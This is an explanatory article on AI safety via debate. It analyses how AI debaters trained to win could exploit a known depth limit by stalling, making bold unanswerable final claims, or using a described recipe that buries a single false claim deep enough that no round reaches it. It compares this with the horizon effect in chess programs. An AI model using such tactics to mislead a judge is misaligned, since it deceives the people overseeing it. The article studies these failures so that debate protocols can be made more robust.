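# Endgame exploitation in AI debate when the debaters know the depth limit

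## How recursive debate works and why it has a depth limit

Debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater. In recursive debate, the debaters pick one contested claim from a larger argument and make it the whole subject of the next round, repeating this until the claim is small enough for the judge to check without help. Designers cap the number of rounds, and this cap is called the depth limit or recursion budget. A debater that can foresee where the debate will stop might put a falsehood into a claim that the opponent will have no round left to challenge. This is called endgame exploitation, and whether it is possible depends a good deal on the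 details of the rules.

### The 2018 game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the debaters are asked to choose a holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees that no further statement would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

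The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses, and they have no reason to cooperate. Some designers instead split a fixed total between the debaters, which creates the same incentives. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study of training with an AI judge, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) collected eight separate verdicts on each debate and rewarded each debater according to its share of them. A debater who won six of the eight verdicts got 0.75, and the opponent got 0.25.

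Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treated this as something to test, since it could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. If it holds, honesty should win at a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. They hoped that in every equilibrium of the debate game both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could, and that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, would get close to such an equilibrium.

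The full case for an answer can be an enormous tree of supporting claims, each with its own support, along with objections and replies. The judge sees only one path down this tree. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, explained to the podcast host Daniel Filan why one path can be enough. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent who wants to win looks for the worst leaf, and that leaf is sound, the rest of the tree is probably sound too. Irving and colleagues made the same point about the board game Go. An amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's opening move can still count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about the opening. The inference fails if the searcher is weak or the debate stops before the searcher reaches the flawed leaf. Barnes told Filan that a single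 transcript is convincing only on the assumption that the unchallenged claims were correct.

Game theorists predict play in a finite game by backward induction. They work out what the player with the last move would do, then what the previous player would do knowing that, and so on back to the first move. Suppose Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday, each makes one statement, and the judge can rank any two destinations correctly. Bob moves last and will name a better place than Alice's if one exists. Alice can foresee this, so she can win only by opening with the best destination. Backward induction favours honesty here, but only because the judge can correctly settle whatever question remains after the last move.

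Irving and colleagues also analyzed the game using complexity theory. In a debate of two statements about a question q, Alice wins if ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, meaning there is some statement x that the judge H accepts whatever reply y Bob gives. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the question, with no limit on time. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, that the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, and that the judge reliably applies a fast procedure to the finished debate. With a fixed number of rounds, the guarantee covers only a class that theorists believe is smaller, so the length of a debate matters even under ideal conditions.

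Their example of counting primes shows why depth matters. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2ⁿ and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. Bob names a false half, Alice splits it again, and after n splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. For a range of about a million (2²⁰), that takes 20 splits. If the debate ended after ten, they would still be arguing about a block of 1,024 numbers, and a judge who can test only one number at a time could not tell who was right. Truncation means ending a debate this way, with a claim still in dispute because the rounds have run out.

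### Recursion under the 2019 rules

Ordinary arguments rarely split so neatly. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's work in the second half of 2019, described debates between people over physics puzzles. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who found the physics confusing. When the debaters wrote free text, the dishonest one could often ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them, or steer the discussion away from the weak part of the argument. So the team wrote recursion into the rules. Each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and an objection that the other defends, and then runs like this:

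1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims, and the whole text, including the claim or objection it supports, must fit into 250 characters.
2. Both then raise objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the structure of the whole argument.
3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater decides whether to concede or challenge each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument it was aimed at.
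4. If there is a challenged objection and the limit is above zero, one such objection becomes the subject of a new round. The limit falls by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole game.
5. If the debaters have conceded every objection, or the limit is zero, the debate goes to arbitration. The judge reads the transcripts of all the rounds, concentrating on the last, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

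A debater may also use an argument slot for cross-examination, which means putting a question to a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and showing the judge the answer. This is meant to catch a debater who quietly changes the meaning of a word between rounds.

The rules do not settle who picks the objection in step 4. To be conservative, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick. In the original form of recursive debate, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent picks the subclaim to challenge. Who picks matters once rounds are scarce, because a debater who chooses what each round examines also has some control over what is left unexamined.

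Barnes and colleagues illustrated the rules with a small version of the prime-counting debate. The dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, and the honest debater objects that there are 8. The next round addresses a supporting claim, that there are 5 primes up to 10 (there are 4). The round after that addresses whether there are 2 primes between 5 and 10 or only one, which a judge can settle by checking a handful of numbers. With a starting limit of 1, the debate would have ended a round earlier, at the count up to 10. Most judges could do that count unaided, so truncation would do no harm here. It would matter for a claim that needed many more rounds before a judge could check it.

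In the round at limit zero, debaters can still object, but there is no step 3, so nobody concedes or challenges anything and the judge has less information. When a debate ends with the limit still above zero, it ends because the debaters conceded any objections that were raised. Barnes and colleagues told the judge to assume in that case that any conceded objection would more likely than not have proved valid in a further round, and that no other claim had an obvious valid objection, since the opponent would have raised it.

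At depth zero, the judge gets no such instruction. The opponent might have refuted a final-round objection if given another round, or might have had to concede it, and the judge can't tell which from the text. The judge has the same problem with supporting claims, which no later round will test. The judge still has the earlier rounds for context and still assumes that exactly one debater is trying to be helpful and truthful, but has to take the last arguments more or less at face value.

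It is harder to say how much the judge loses, because Barnes and colleagues doubted the inference even at depths above zero and were "pretty sure" that it misdescribed how a judge should update. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning has reason to raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater has reason to challenge it only if the chance of winning that dispute is higher than the chance of winning after conceding the objection. An honest debater who is comfortably ahead might therefore concede a bad objection to avoid risking the whole game on it, so a concession is fairly rough evidence of what the debaters believe.

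### Why there is a limit, and how debaters learn it

Two debaters could in principle continue until they reached a claim the judge can check, but judges have limited time. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. Their character limits allow up to 1,000 characters per round, so after ten rounds a judge would have to read perhaps 1,700 words of dense physics in those ten minutes, with very little time to think. Irving and colleagues worried that a long debate could be too hard to judge even if every step were easy to check in isolation. They imagined a debate of 100 statements and a judge who could follow only three at a time. They also suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, which would save human time but would not make a long transcript easier to judge.

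The computation required can also rise steeply with depth. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a recursive protocol that runs to a fixed depth d, where a human judges the one remaining subclaim. At each level the second debater picks a subclaim at random, weighted so that a lie is reasonably likely to be found. One run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. In the paper's example of a claim that rests on a majority of published papers, with two thirds said to support it, ρ is 4. If every level were like that, the guaranteed chance of catching the lie in one run would be 1 in 1,024 at depth 5 and about one in a million at depth 10, and the debaters would have to repeat the debate enough times to make up for those low odds.

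The research group Arcadia Alignment ran into a similar problem in 2026 when it simulated debate training by backward induction, finding the most damaging critiques of each proposed solution and then favouring the solutions that survived them. With 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost around $500. Another turn would multiply the calls again. A single debate costs far less because it follows one path instead of exploring the whole tree.

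Researchers therefore tend to keep debates short. The debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) ran for three rounds, the fewest that allowed a reasonable exchange, since a debater could criticise the opponent in the second round and answer criticism in the third. Irving and colleagues said a debate should be long enough that, by the final statement, further argument would no longer sway the judge. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question cannot be settled in the time allowed.

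Debaters can learn the depth limit from the rules or from their prompt. Under the 2019 rules, the limit is part of the game, and anyone who knows the starting number can count down. Elsewhere, researchers put the limit in the prompt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater is told that the debate "will last for 3 rounds".

Leaving the number of turns out of the prompt may not hide it from the debaters. None of the prompts that Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters includes it, but each version of their game had a fixed order of turns: a solution and a critique, or a solution, a critique and a rebuttal. A model that plays the same game repeatedly and is rewarded based on the result could adapt to the fixed ending.

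A limit can also exist without the debaters knowing where it falls. The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) learned from their instructions only that there would be a number of rounds and that the judge would eventually end the debate, so they could not reason backwards from a particular last move.

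## The argument that a known limit rewards false claims

The argument that debaters trained to win will exploit a known depth limit has five premises:

1. Some claims have a support depth greater than the limit. Support depth is the number of rounds it takes to bring a claim down to checkable claims, meaning ones the judge can decide correctly without further debate.
2. A debater can foresee which claims these are.
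3. A debater can steer the dispute towards them, by choosing how to break up a claim or which objection to pursue.
4. The judge often accepts a false claim that nobody has been able to challenge.
5. The opponent cannot show the judge that this is happening.

All five are open to doubt, and a debate can go wrong without all of them, as a small example shows.

### An example with 172 primes

There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose one debater, the liar, says there are 173, and the debate follows the halving procedure of Irving and colleagues, with the liar stating the counts and the opponent picking the false half. The judge can count the primes among 16 numbers but no more, so the debate needs six halvings. If the liar always puts the extra prime in the upper half, it goes like this:

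| Halvings so far | Disputed range | Numbers in the range | True count | Liar's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | 1,024 | 172 | 173 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | 512 | 75 | 76 |
| 2 | 769 to 1,024 | 256 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 | 897 to 1,024 | 128 | 18 | 19 |
| 4 | 961 to 1,024 | 64 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 993 to 1,024 | 32 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 1,009 to 1,024 | 16 | 4 | 5 |

With a depth limit of six, backward induction leads to a true answer. At the end, the judge counts four primes and rules against the liar. One round earlier, the opponent can foresee that ruling and will pick the half with the false count. The same holds at every earlier round, so a lie is bound to lose, and a debater who sees this will open with the true count, 172.

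With a limit of four, the debate stops while the two sides are still arguing about 64 numbers. The liar says 11, the opponent says 10, and the judge can't check that many numbers. If the judge does no better than flip a coin, then at the last step the liar has a 50% chance of winning the debate. The chance is the same at every earlier step, because no choice of halves would have led to a dispute the judge could settle. With a limit of six, the liar would have lost every time.

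The true answer does no better, though. If a debater opens with 172, the opponent can insist on 173, narrow the dispute to the same 64 numbers and also win half the time. So in this example truncation removes the penalty for lying without adding any reward. A lie is the better choice only if something else favours it, such as the opponent having already taken the true answer or the false one appealing more to the judge. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, the rules assigned one debater the wrong answer to defend.

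### How well the premises hold up

Irving and colleagues gave a good reason to doubt that many claims need more rounds than a reasonable limit allows. Even when each step of an argument depends on the one before, a debater can state the conclusion of the first half of the steps, and the dispute can then move into one half or the other. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so ten rounds are enough for an argument of about a thousand steps.

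The trick works only if a debater can state the halfway point in a form the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues considered a long computation whose state at any moment is larger than the whole debate transcript. A debater can then describe the halfway state only vaguely, so many exact states fit the description and the opponent can't tell which half contains the error. Their human debaters had a milder version of this problem when writing 250 characters about physics. One used the ambiguous phrase "the displacement of the iceberg", switching as convenient between the ice alone and the ice together with a large air bubble inside it.

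In *Debate update*, a 2020 follow-up to that work, Barnes and Christiano drew parts of the honest argument trees for two physics questions. Each tree had around 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. If every claim rests on two others, a tree of 60 or 70 claims is roughly five or six levels deep, and a lopsided tree is deeper. A limit of three rounds would therefore be too short for some honest arguments about a physics puzzle, while a limit of ten would probably be enough for most.

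In the prime example, the liar can easily predict how many rounds a claim would take by counting halvings. In ordinary language a debater may have little idea, since the number depends on what the opponent objects to and what the judge already understands. Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater could build an argument whose flaw neither side could locate. A debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can hardly plan to place it beyond the depth limit.

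But a debater may not need to choose where to hide a flaw. Barnes and Christiano describe a recipe that pushes a single flaw down to any depth. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a proposition A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". One of the two must be false. The debater defends A by picking another even-odds proposition B and asserting "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A", and defends "if A, then F" in the same way with a third proposition, C. There are now four claims, exactly one of them is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Another level gives eight claims with one false, and after ten levels it is one in 1,024. The debater never has to know which claim is false, only that more levels make it harder to find.

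Steering matters when some routes are shorter than others, so it plays no part in the prime example, where every route is equally long. Suppose instead that the rules let the liar divide the range anywhere. The liar can then split off 16 numbers at a time, count the primes in them correctly and leave the extra prime in the remainder. The opponent correctly picks the remainder each time, but after four rounds it still contains 960 numbers. Getting down to 16 would take 63 rounds instead of six. Letting the opponent choose which part to pursue is therefore not enough, because whoever writes the breakdown has already decided how deep the false part lies.

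The 2019 rules gave the dishonest side even more control, since they let the dishonest debater pick the objection for the next round. One alternative is to pick at random which debater decides. Barnes and Christiano saw that a dishonest debater could then raise the same question whenever it had control, so the debate might go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge could understand. They responded by having both debaters say, after each round, whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If one will, that debater chooses where to go next, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose. This rule discourages stalling, but it doesn't help when a lie is too deep to reach by any route, and a debater who is about to lose may accept a small penalty to keep going.

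In the framework of Barnes and colleagues, the judge assumes that an argument is correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it. This assumption has little support at the depth limit, but a judge who knows the limit can treat the last round's claims as unproved.

A procedure can also decline to answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a protocol that returns no answer if small variations in its input probabilities would change the result. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't produce a false output. A designer could treat truncated debates in a similar way.

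A sceptical judge weakens the argument for endgame exploitation but doesn't defeat it. The liar with 173 primes needed only a judge who could do no better than a coin flip. For a debater with a losing case, any chance of acceptance is better than a dispute that reaches the bottom.

In the example about primes, the opponent can truthfully tell the judge that four rounds will never settle the liar's count. But the liar can say the same about the count of 172, so the judge learns nothing from either remark. If the opponent admits to not knowing where the flaw is, the liar can copy that just as easily. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, considered a second debate about whether one side was arguing unfairly, and warned that this could be even harder to judge than the original question.

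A designer of the later debate rules suggested how cross-examination could help the opponent, in the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Each debater would commit to a whole argument tree, then point to the weakest claim in the other's tree or to a branch that never reaches anything checkable. The designer also argued that an answer with a tree shallower than the limit will beat answers whose trees are all deeper. This is a strong reply when the truth has a short argument, but it doesn't help with 172 against 173, since both counts need six halvings. The designer accepted that debaters have no incentive to be honest when no answer has a short enough tree. Cross-examination was meant to solve that problem too, but for very large trees only if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

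### Demski, Shah and the last word

Demski's essay assumes that every bad argument has a defeater, an argument that convinces the judge it is bad, and that a bad defeater has a defeater too. Good arguments may also have defeaters, which are dishonest replies that persuade the judge until someone answers them. In that case, a debater who has run out of honest replies can keep rebutting the opponent instead of conceding. The judge changes sides with each reply, so the debater wins if the debate stops after its own turn. Demski put the odds of that at 50–50, whereas a debater who concedes is certain to lose, and proposed a scoring rule meant to make conceding the better choice.

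Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered in the comments that a losing debater's refusal to stop doesn't by itself upset an honest equilibrium. The equilibrium depends on what wins, and that depends on whether arguments run out before the debate does. Shah described three cases:

- All arguments end within the limit. Sooner or later the honest debater says something that has no dishonest defeater. Honesty always wins and is the only equilibrium.
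- Most arguments end quickly, but some go on forever. Honesty usually pays, but a debater can sometimes swap it for a dishonest strategy that does equally well.
- No arguments end, because every statement, honest or dishonest, has a defeater. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but dishonest play is too.

Designers can move a dispute from one case to another by changing the limit. The argument over 173 primes ends in time if the limit is six, but a limit of four cuts it off early, just as it would an argument that never ends.

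Shah also pointed out that when the debaters take turns, continuing to argue helps a debater only if its opponent has already taken the honest side. The first speaker still does best by telling the truth, and Shah expected both debaters to be honest if they chose their answers at the same time. Demski agreed that this was an equilibrium but called it very weak, since the second speaker does equally well by lying or conceding. Demski argued that training against perfect opponents would not select against a debater that is honest except when it would otherwise have to concede, and that training against opponents who sometimes miss the honest refutation could select for this behavior. Endgame exploitation is perhaps most likely to arise this way in practice, because it requires no plan to deceive from the outset.

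Shah went further on the case where no arguments end. If everything has a defeater, the players cannot tell from the game which statements are honest, so no scoring rule that relies on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium. Shah suspected that either the second speaker would concede to whatever the first had said, or the two would keep defeating each other until the last speaker won. Demski accepted this and added a note conceding that the essay offered little reason to prefer the new scoring. Demski still hoped that dishonest defeaters, even if they always exist, might be harder to find in training than honest ones.

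Shah gave a short proof that honesty wins in debates with no depth limit. It assumes that every question with a correct answer has a finite tree of subquestions and answers. It also assumes that a human judge can check the answers at the bottom, can check each higher answer if given the ones beneath it, and never approves a wrong answer when the answers beneath it are right. The honest first speaker states an answer and the subanswers that support it. The opponent must either concede or dispute a subanswer, and each dispute takes the debate one level down. Since the tree is finite, the debate eventually reaches the bottom, where the judge checks the claim and the honest debater wins. No strategy can do better than always winning, so honesty is an equilibrium for the first speaker. If both debaters speak at once, a similar argument gives an honest debater at least an even chance of winning,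 which is the most anyone can guarantee in a symmetric game.

Demski accepted the proof only if the opponent must attack the first speaker's own claims, and gave an example about 2 + 2. The first speaker breaks the sum down correctly: 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The opponent ignores these claims and argues instead that 2 + 2 must be 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 3 is one more than 2. When the first speaker asks which of the original claims is wrong, the opponent replies that the argument tree may be too big to search, and that something in it must be wrong because 2 + 2 is 5. If the debate then moves into the opponent's tree, the opponent can keep breaking the problem up in the same way and never reach the contradiction.

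Shah preferred rules that require each debater to explore the other's argument. Demski pointed out that the 2019 rules don't ensure this, because a dishonest debater who chooses the next objection can pick one that leads into its own endless tree. Shah proposed exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work. The honest tree would then still be explored, provided that the debate was long enough to reach the bottom of it.

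The proof fails once the debate has a fixed length, because it would then need every question to have a checkable tree of depth at most N, where N is the limit. Shah wrote that this is "presumably not true." If a question has no such tree, its correct answer has a support depth greater than N. The argument for endgame exploitation starts with such questions, so Shah's remark supports the first of the five premises. The remark doesn't show that a liar would benefit, only that the proof no longer rules it out.

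### What Kovařík and Carey prove about short debates

Kovařík and Carey worked out what happens in a simple model when a debate is cut to N rounds. In their model, called feature debate, a world is an endless list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for some quantity f that depends on the features and also lies between 0 and 1. The debaters know the whole world. They give answers a₁ and a₂, chance decides who argues first, and in each of N rounds each debater reveals one feature to the judge. The judge then works out f̂, the expected value of f given the 2N features on show. The first debater scores

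|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the other scores the negative of that, so each wants the judge's estimate to end up closer to its own answer.

The debaters in this model cannot lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey excluded such lies because the opponent could point one out, and the judge could then test the claim and punish the liar. A debater can still give a false answer, but can mislead the judge only by choosing which true facts to reveal.

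If f depends on at most N features, debaters who play optimally give the correct answer, because either one can reveal all the relevant features in its own N turns, whatever the other does. If f depends on N + 1 features, one more than a debater has turns to reveal, the error can be as large as possible. For some questions it equals 1 in the worst world, and for others it averages ½.

For example, debate can fail on a question whose answer is 1 if N + 1 particular features all equal exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. If they do all equal 1, the honest debater needs N + 1 turns to prove it but has only N. The opponent reveals other features. The judge, who initially thought it almost impossible that all N + 1 features would equal 1, still estimates 0 at the end.

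In another example, every feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the question is whether an odd number of the N + 1 relevant features equal 1. The last hidden feature can always flip the answer, so the judge's estimate stays at ½ until all the relevant features are revealed. Either debater can prevent this by revealing none of them. The only optimal answer for both debaters is ½, which is wrong in every world.

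The model also includes stalling. Kovařík and Carey build questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which at first don't affect the judge's estimate. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a stronger version, a single point takes k turns to explain away. A debater who saved such a point until the opponent had fewer than k turns left would win with a true statement.

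These results show that truncation can mislead a judge even when nobody says anything false about the facts, but they carry over only partly to recursive debate. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their debaters can't make high-level claims, an ability they consider critical to whether debate works. Such claims make it easy to settle whether all the features equal 1. The honest debater says that they do, the opponent has to name one that doesn't, and the judge checks it. The question about odd and even still needs some depth, but far less. A debater can state whether the number is odd or even for each half of the features, as in the prime example, so 1,024 features take ten halvings instead of 1,024 rounds. The depth limit still determines whether a recursive debate succeeds, but the same limit allows much longer arguments.

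The judge in the model also updates correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to show. A judge who considered why nobody had revealed the relevant features might do better, although in the odd-or-even question the debaters with the right and wrong answers would look much the same.

Cutting a debate short does little harm for some questions and the most harm when the whole answer depends on one last detail. Kovařík and Carey studied a version in which each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature in the list can affect the answer only half as much as the one before. If L measures how much the answer can vary overall, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. The bound is L/4 after four rounds and L/16 after sixteen. A judge who wanted only a rough count of the primes up to 1,024 would likewise lose very little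 by accepting 173.

Designers could look for the damage by checking how much the result changes when the debaters swap places, as Kovařík and Carey suggest. In their model, optimal answers can fall anywhere between the two estimates that the judge would reach under the two orders of play. If those estimates are a distance δ apart, the error can't be guaranteed to be smaller than δ/2, so a large change is a bad sign. But the error can be large even when the change is small. For both of the failing questions above, the judge ends with the same estimate whoever goes first, and the errors are still 1 and ½.

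### Whether the exact limit matters

A debater may know that there is a limit without knowing what it is. Suppose a liar can choose how deep to place a lie, and the lie survives if it is deeper than the limit. If extra depth has no downside for the liar, going deeper never reduces the chance of survival. The liar should then go as deep as possible whether the limit is 3, 30 or unknown, so hiding the number from the debaters does not help.

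Demski made a related point to Shah. In a debate of finite but unknown length, a dishonest debater who must state the size of its argument can choose one that makes the contradiction hard to reach. Demski also expected that training on long chains of debate could produce "subtle arguments that push the inconsistencies ever-further-out", and a debater can learn to do that without knowing the limit.

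Hiding the limit can deter lies if depth lowers a debater's score. Suppose a win is worth 1, each level of depth subtracts 0.12, and the limit is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A liar who knows the limit places the lie one level below it, which is worthwhile for limits up to seven, where the eight levels subtract 0.96. For a liar who doesn't know the limit, each extra level raises the lie's chance of survival by at most 0.1 but subtracts 0.12, so no lie is worthwhile. If each level subtracts only 0.05, the uninformed liar goes down eleven levels, where the lie is certain to survive, and gains 0.45 overall. A liar who knew the limit would gain about 0.68 on average, so secrecy cuts the gain by a third but doesn't stop the lie.

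It therefore matters how hard it is for debaters to add depth to an argument, and nobody seems to have measured this for trained debaters. The recipe from Barnes and Christiano suggests that it could be easy, since each new level needs only another plausible proposition with roughly even odds. Penalties for recursion would make it harder, as would a judge who distrusted elaborate arguments. Cross-examination might also make it harder, because a debater has to keep more answers consistent in a deeper tree.

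Sometimes the question fixes how many rounds it takes to expose a lie. When the rules require equal halves, exposing the false claim of 173 primes takes six rounds whatever the liar does, so the liar can only choose whether to make it. If both sides know that the limit is four, truth and lie each win half the time. If the limit is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, half of the possible debates are long enough to expose the lie. Against an opponent who argues the other side, the true answer then wins three quarters of the time and the false one a quarter. This uncertainty gives a debater who is free to choose a reason to open with the truth, but not a debater already stuck with the false answer, who still prefers a one-in-four chance of winning to none.

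Knowing exactly when the debate ends matters most for a simple lie that needs no elaborate argument behind it. Such a lie works only in the final statement, because the opponent refutes it if it comes even one turn earlier. Kovařík and Carey note that a debater who is certain that the opponent can't respond "can get away with making much bolder claims." They did not consider the resulting unfairness a direct concern, since designers can randomise the order or have both debaters speak at once. Speaking at once puts the debaters on an equal footing, but if both know that the round is the last, each can still make a bold claim that the other has no chance to answer.

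## The horizon effect in game-tree search and the remedy of stopping only at settled claims

Chess programmers faced a similar problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. A program that looks ahead a fixed number of moves can play badly because of something that happens just beyond that point. Programmers found partial remedies, most of which continue the search while something important is unsettled, and debate designers can borrow them.

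### How the horizon effect works

Early chess programs listed their possible moves, the opponent's replies, their own answers to those replies, and so on to a fixed depth, measured in plies (one ply is one move by one player). They scored the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula based largely on counting the pieces. They then worked backwards, choosing the move with the highest score on their own turns and assuming the opponent would choose the one with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, is backward induction with an estimate in place of the game's real result.

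Programs had to stop early because the number of positions grows so fast. With ten moves to consider at each turn, five plies lead to 100,000 final positions and ten plies to 10 billion.

Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and attributed it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rules for ending the search. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), includes an example in which a black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4 and the bishop can't be saved. The program searches three plies and then checks for captures.

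The program, playing White, first considers retreating its bishop to b3. Black then traps the bishop by pushing a pawn to c4, and the search shows that White will lose the piece. The program next considers pushing a pawn to e5. Black's best reply is to take that pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3. Black can still trap the bishop by pushing the pawn to c4, but that would be the fourth ply, and the program searches only three. It therefore evaluates the line as giving up a pawn to save a bishop.

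After Black takes the pawn, the program searches again and finds the bishop still in danger. It gives up a rook for a black bishop, which again delays the retreat to b3 until the third ply. By the usual values (1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop and 5 for a rook), White has lost three points by delaying twice and will lose three more with the trapped bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

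In what Berliner called the negative horizon effect, the program plays diversionary moves that only delay an unavoidable loss. In the positive horizon effect, the program pursues a gain that won't last, or takes one too early. In one of Berliner's positions, White wants a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once with a pawn. In a five-ply search, White first trades a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, which uses up four plies, and the knight lands on e5 on the fifth. The search ends before Black's pawn can move, so the program counts the knight as well placed.

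In another position, White has a pawn close to promotion. Pushing it immediately forces Black to give up a knight for it, a gain that a three-ply search can find. If White made two bishop moves first, the pawn would be certain to become a queen, and Black could not give up the knight to stop it. Berliner thought deeper search was the wrong remedy for this kind of mistake, because the program mainly lacked the knowledge that it could delay taking a gain.

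### How well the comparison fits debate

In a truncated debate, the judge acts as the evaluation function and scores an unfinished position. A debater who stalls until the rounds run out is using the delaying tactic from Berliner's bishop example. A bold claim in the final statement resembles the knight that reaches e5 on the last ply.

A chess program searches to plan a game that continues after the search, so the opponent's next move can expose a bad plan. A debate ends at its horizon, where the judge's verdict is the result and training rewards whoever won it. If a chess game stopped after three plies and an arbiter counted the pieces, giving up a pawn to keep a bishop on the board would be good play. A stronger chess program avoids the horizon effect by seeing further, but seeing further makes a debater better at finding moves that look good to the judge when the debate stops.

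The effect also misleads a different party in debate, where a player who can see past the depth limit deceives a judge who can't. Berliner's program is misled by its own search, and its opponent only has to play sensible moves. Debate is closer to how people used to play against chess computers. According to David Eppstein's lecture notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (UC Irvine, 1997), exploiting the horizon effect was once an easy way to beat them.

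*Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 article, describes one such trick. Black has a knight stuck in the corner. If White takes it immediately, White loses, because Black's king then advances to support its pawns. Friedel moved the white king away from the knight. The computer, playing Black, could have won by advancing its king, but its search showed White's king returning to take the knight. So it pushed a pawn to where White's bishop could take it, which delayed the loss of the knight beyond its search depth. Later it gave up a second pawn for the same reason, and White had a draw.

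Friedel needed some idea of how far ahead the computer searched, because the loss had to lie just inside the horizon, where a single sacrifice could push it out. If the white king had stayed beside the knight, the search would have shown that the knight was lost whatever the computer played, and the computer would have ignored the threat and won. A debater who can add any number of levels to an argument doesn't need to place the loss so precisely.

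The comparison with Friedel's trick leaves out the opponent. Nobody was there to warn the computer, but in a debate the other debater can also see the trick and point it out. This warning helps if the judge can check it. In the dispute over 172 or 173 primes, both debaters can truthfully give the same warning, so it doesn't help the judge.

### Searching until the position is quiet

Suppose each side has a queen and the two queens attack each other. A count of the pieces says that the position is equal, but whoever moves next wins a queen. The count means little until someone has played out the capture. Chess programmers call a position quiet, or quiescent, when no such change is about to happen, and they wrote programs to evaluate only quiet positions. In the version that UC Irvine's notes describe, quiescence search works like this:

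1. Search every move to the fixed depth.
2. At that depth, look for captures. If there are none, apply the evaluation function.
3. If there are captures, search only those moves, but let either player pass instead of capturing. Some programs include checks as well.
4. When both players pass, apply the evaluation function and carry the score back up the tree.

If the extra search is limited to captures, it has to end. A chess game starts with 32 pieces and nobody can capture the two kings, so no line can contain more than 30 captures.

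The program in Berliner's bishop example already did this. Its quiescence search looked only at captures, but the move that traps the bishop is an ordinary pawn push, so the program treated the position as quiet when White was about to lose a piece. Berliner explained that programs used one set of rules for the main search and a narrower set for the check at the end, so a delaying move could shift a problem from the first into the second, where the program would miss it.

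Berliner preferred to cure the horizon effect by using the same rules throughout the search. The experimental program CAPS-II did this, and kept the search manageable by considering an average of only 1.5 to 3 moves at each position. A ten-ply search would therefore reach at most about 59,000 final positions. CAPS-II solved tactical problems that were too deep for other programs of the day, but it didn't play a complete game well.

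Other programmers extended the search in selected places. The chess programmer Richard Greenblatt and a group at Northwestern University had their programs look two plies further whenever a new line seemed best, to see whether the reason for preferring it still held. In the bishop example, those two plies show that sacrificing the pawn solves nothing. But they reveal only threats that take one move to carry out, and Berliner concluded that "merely shifting the horizon" could not deal with the effect adequately.

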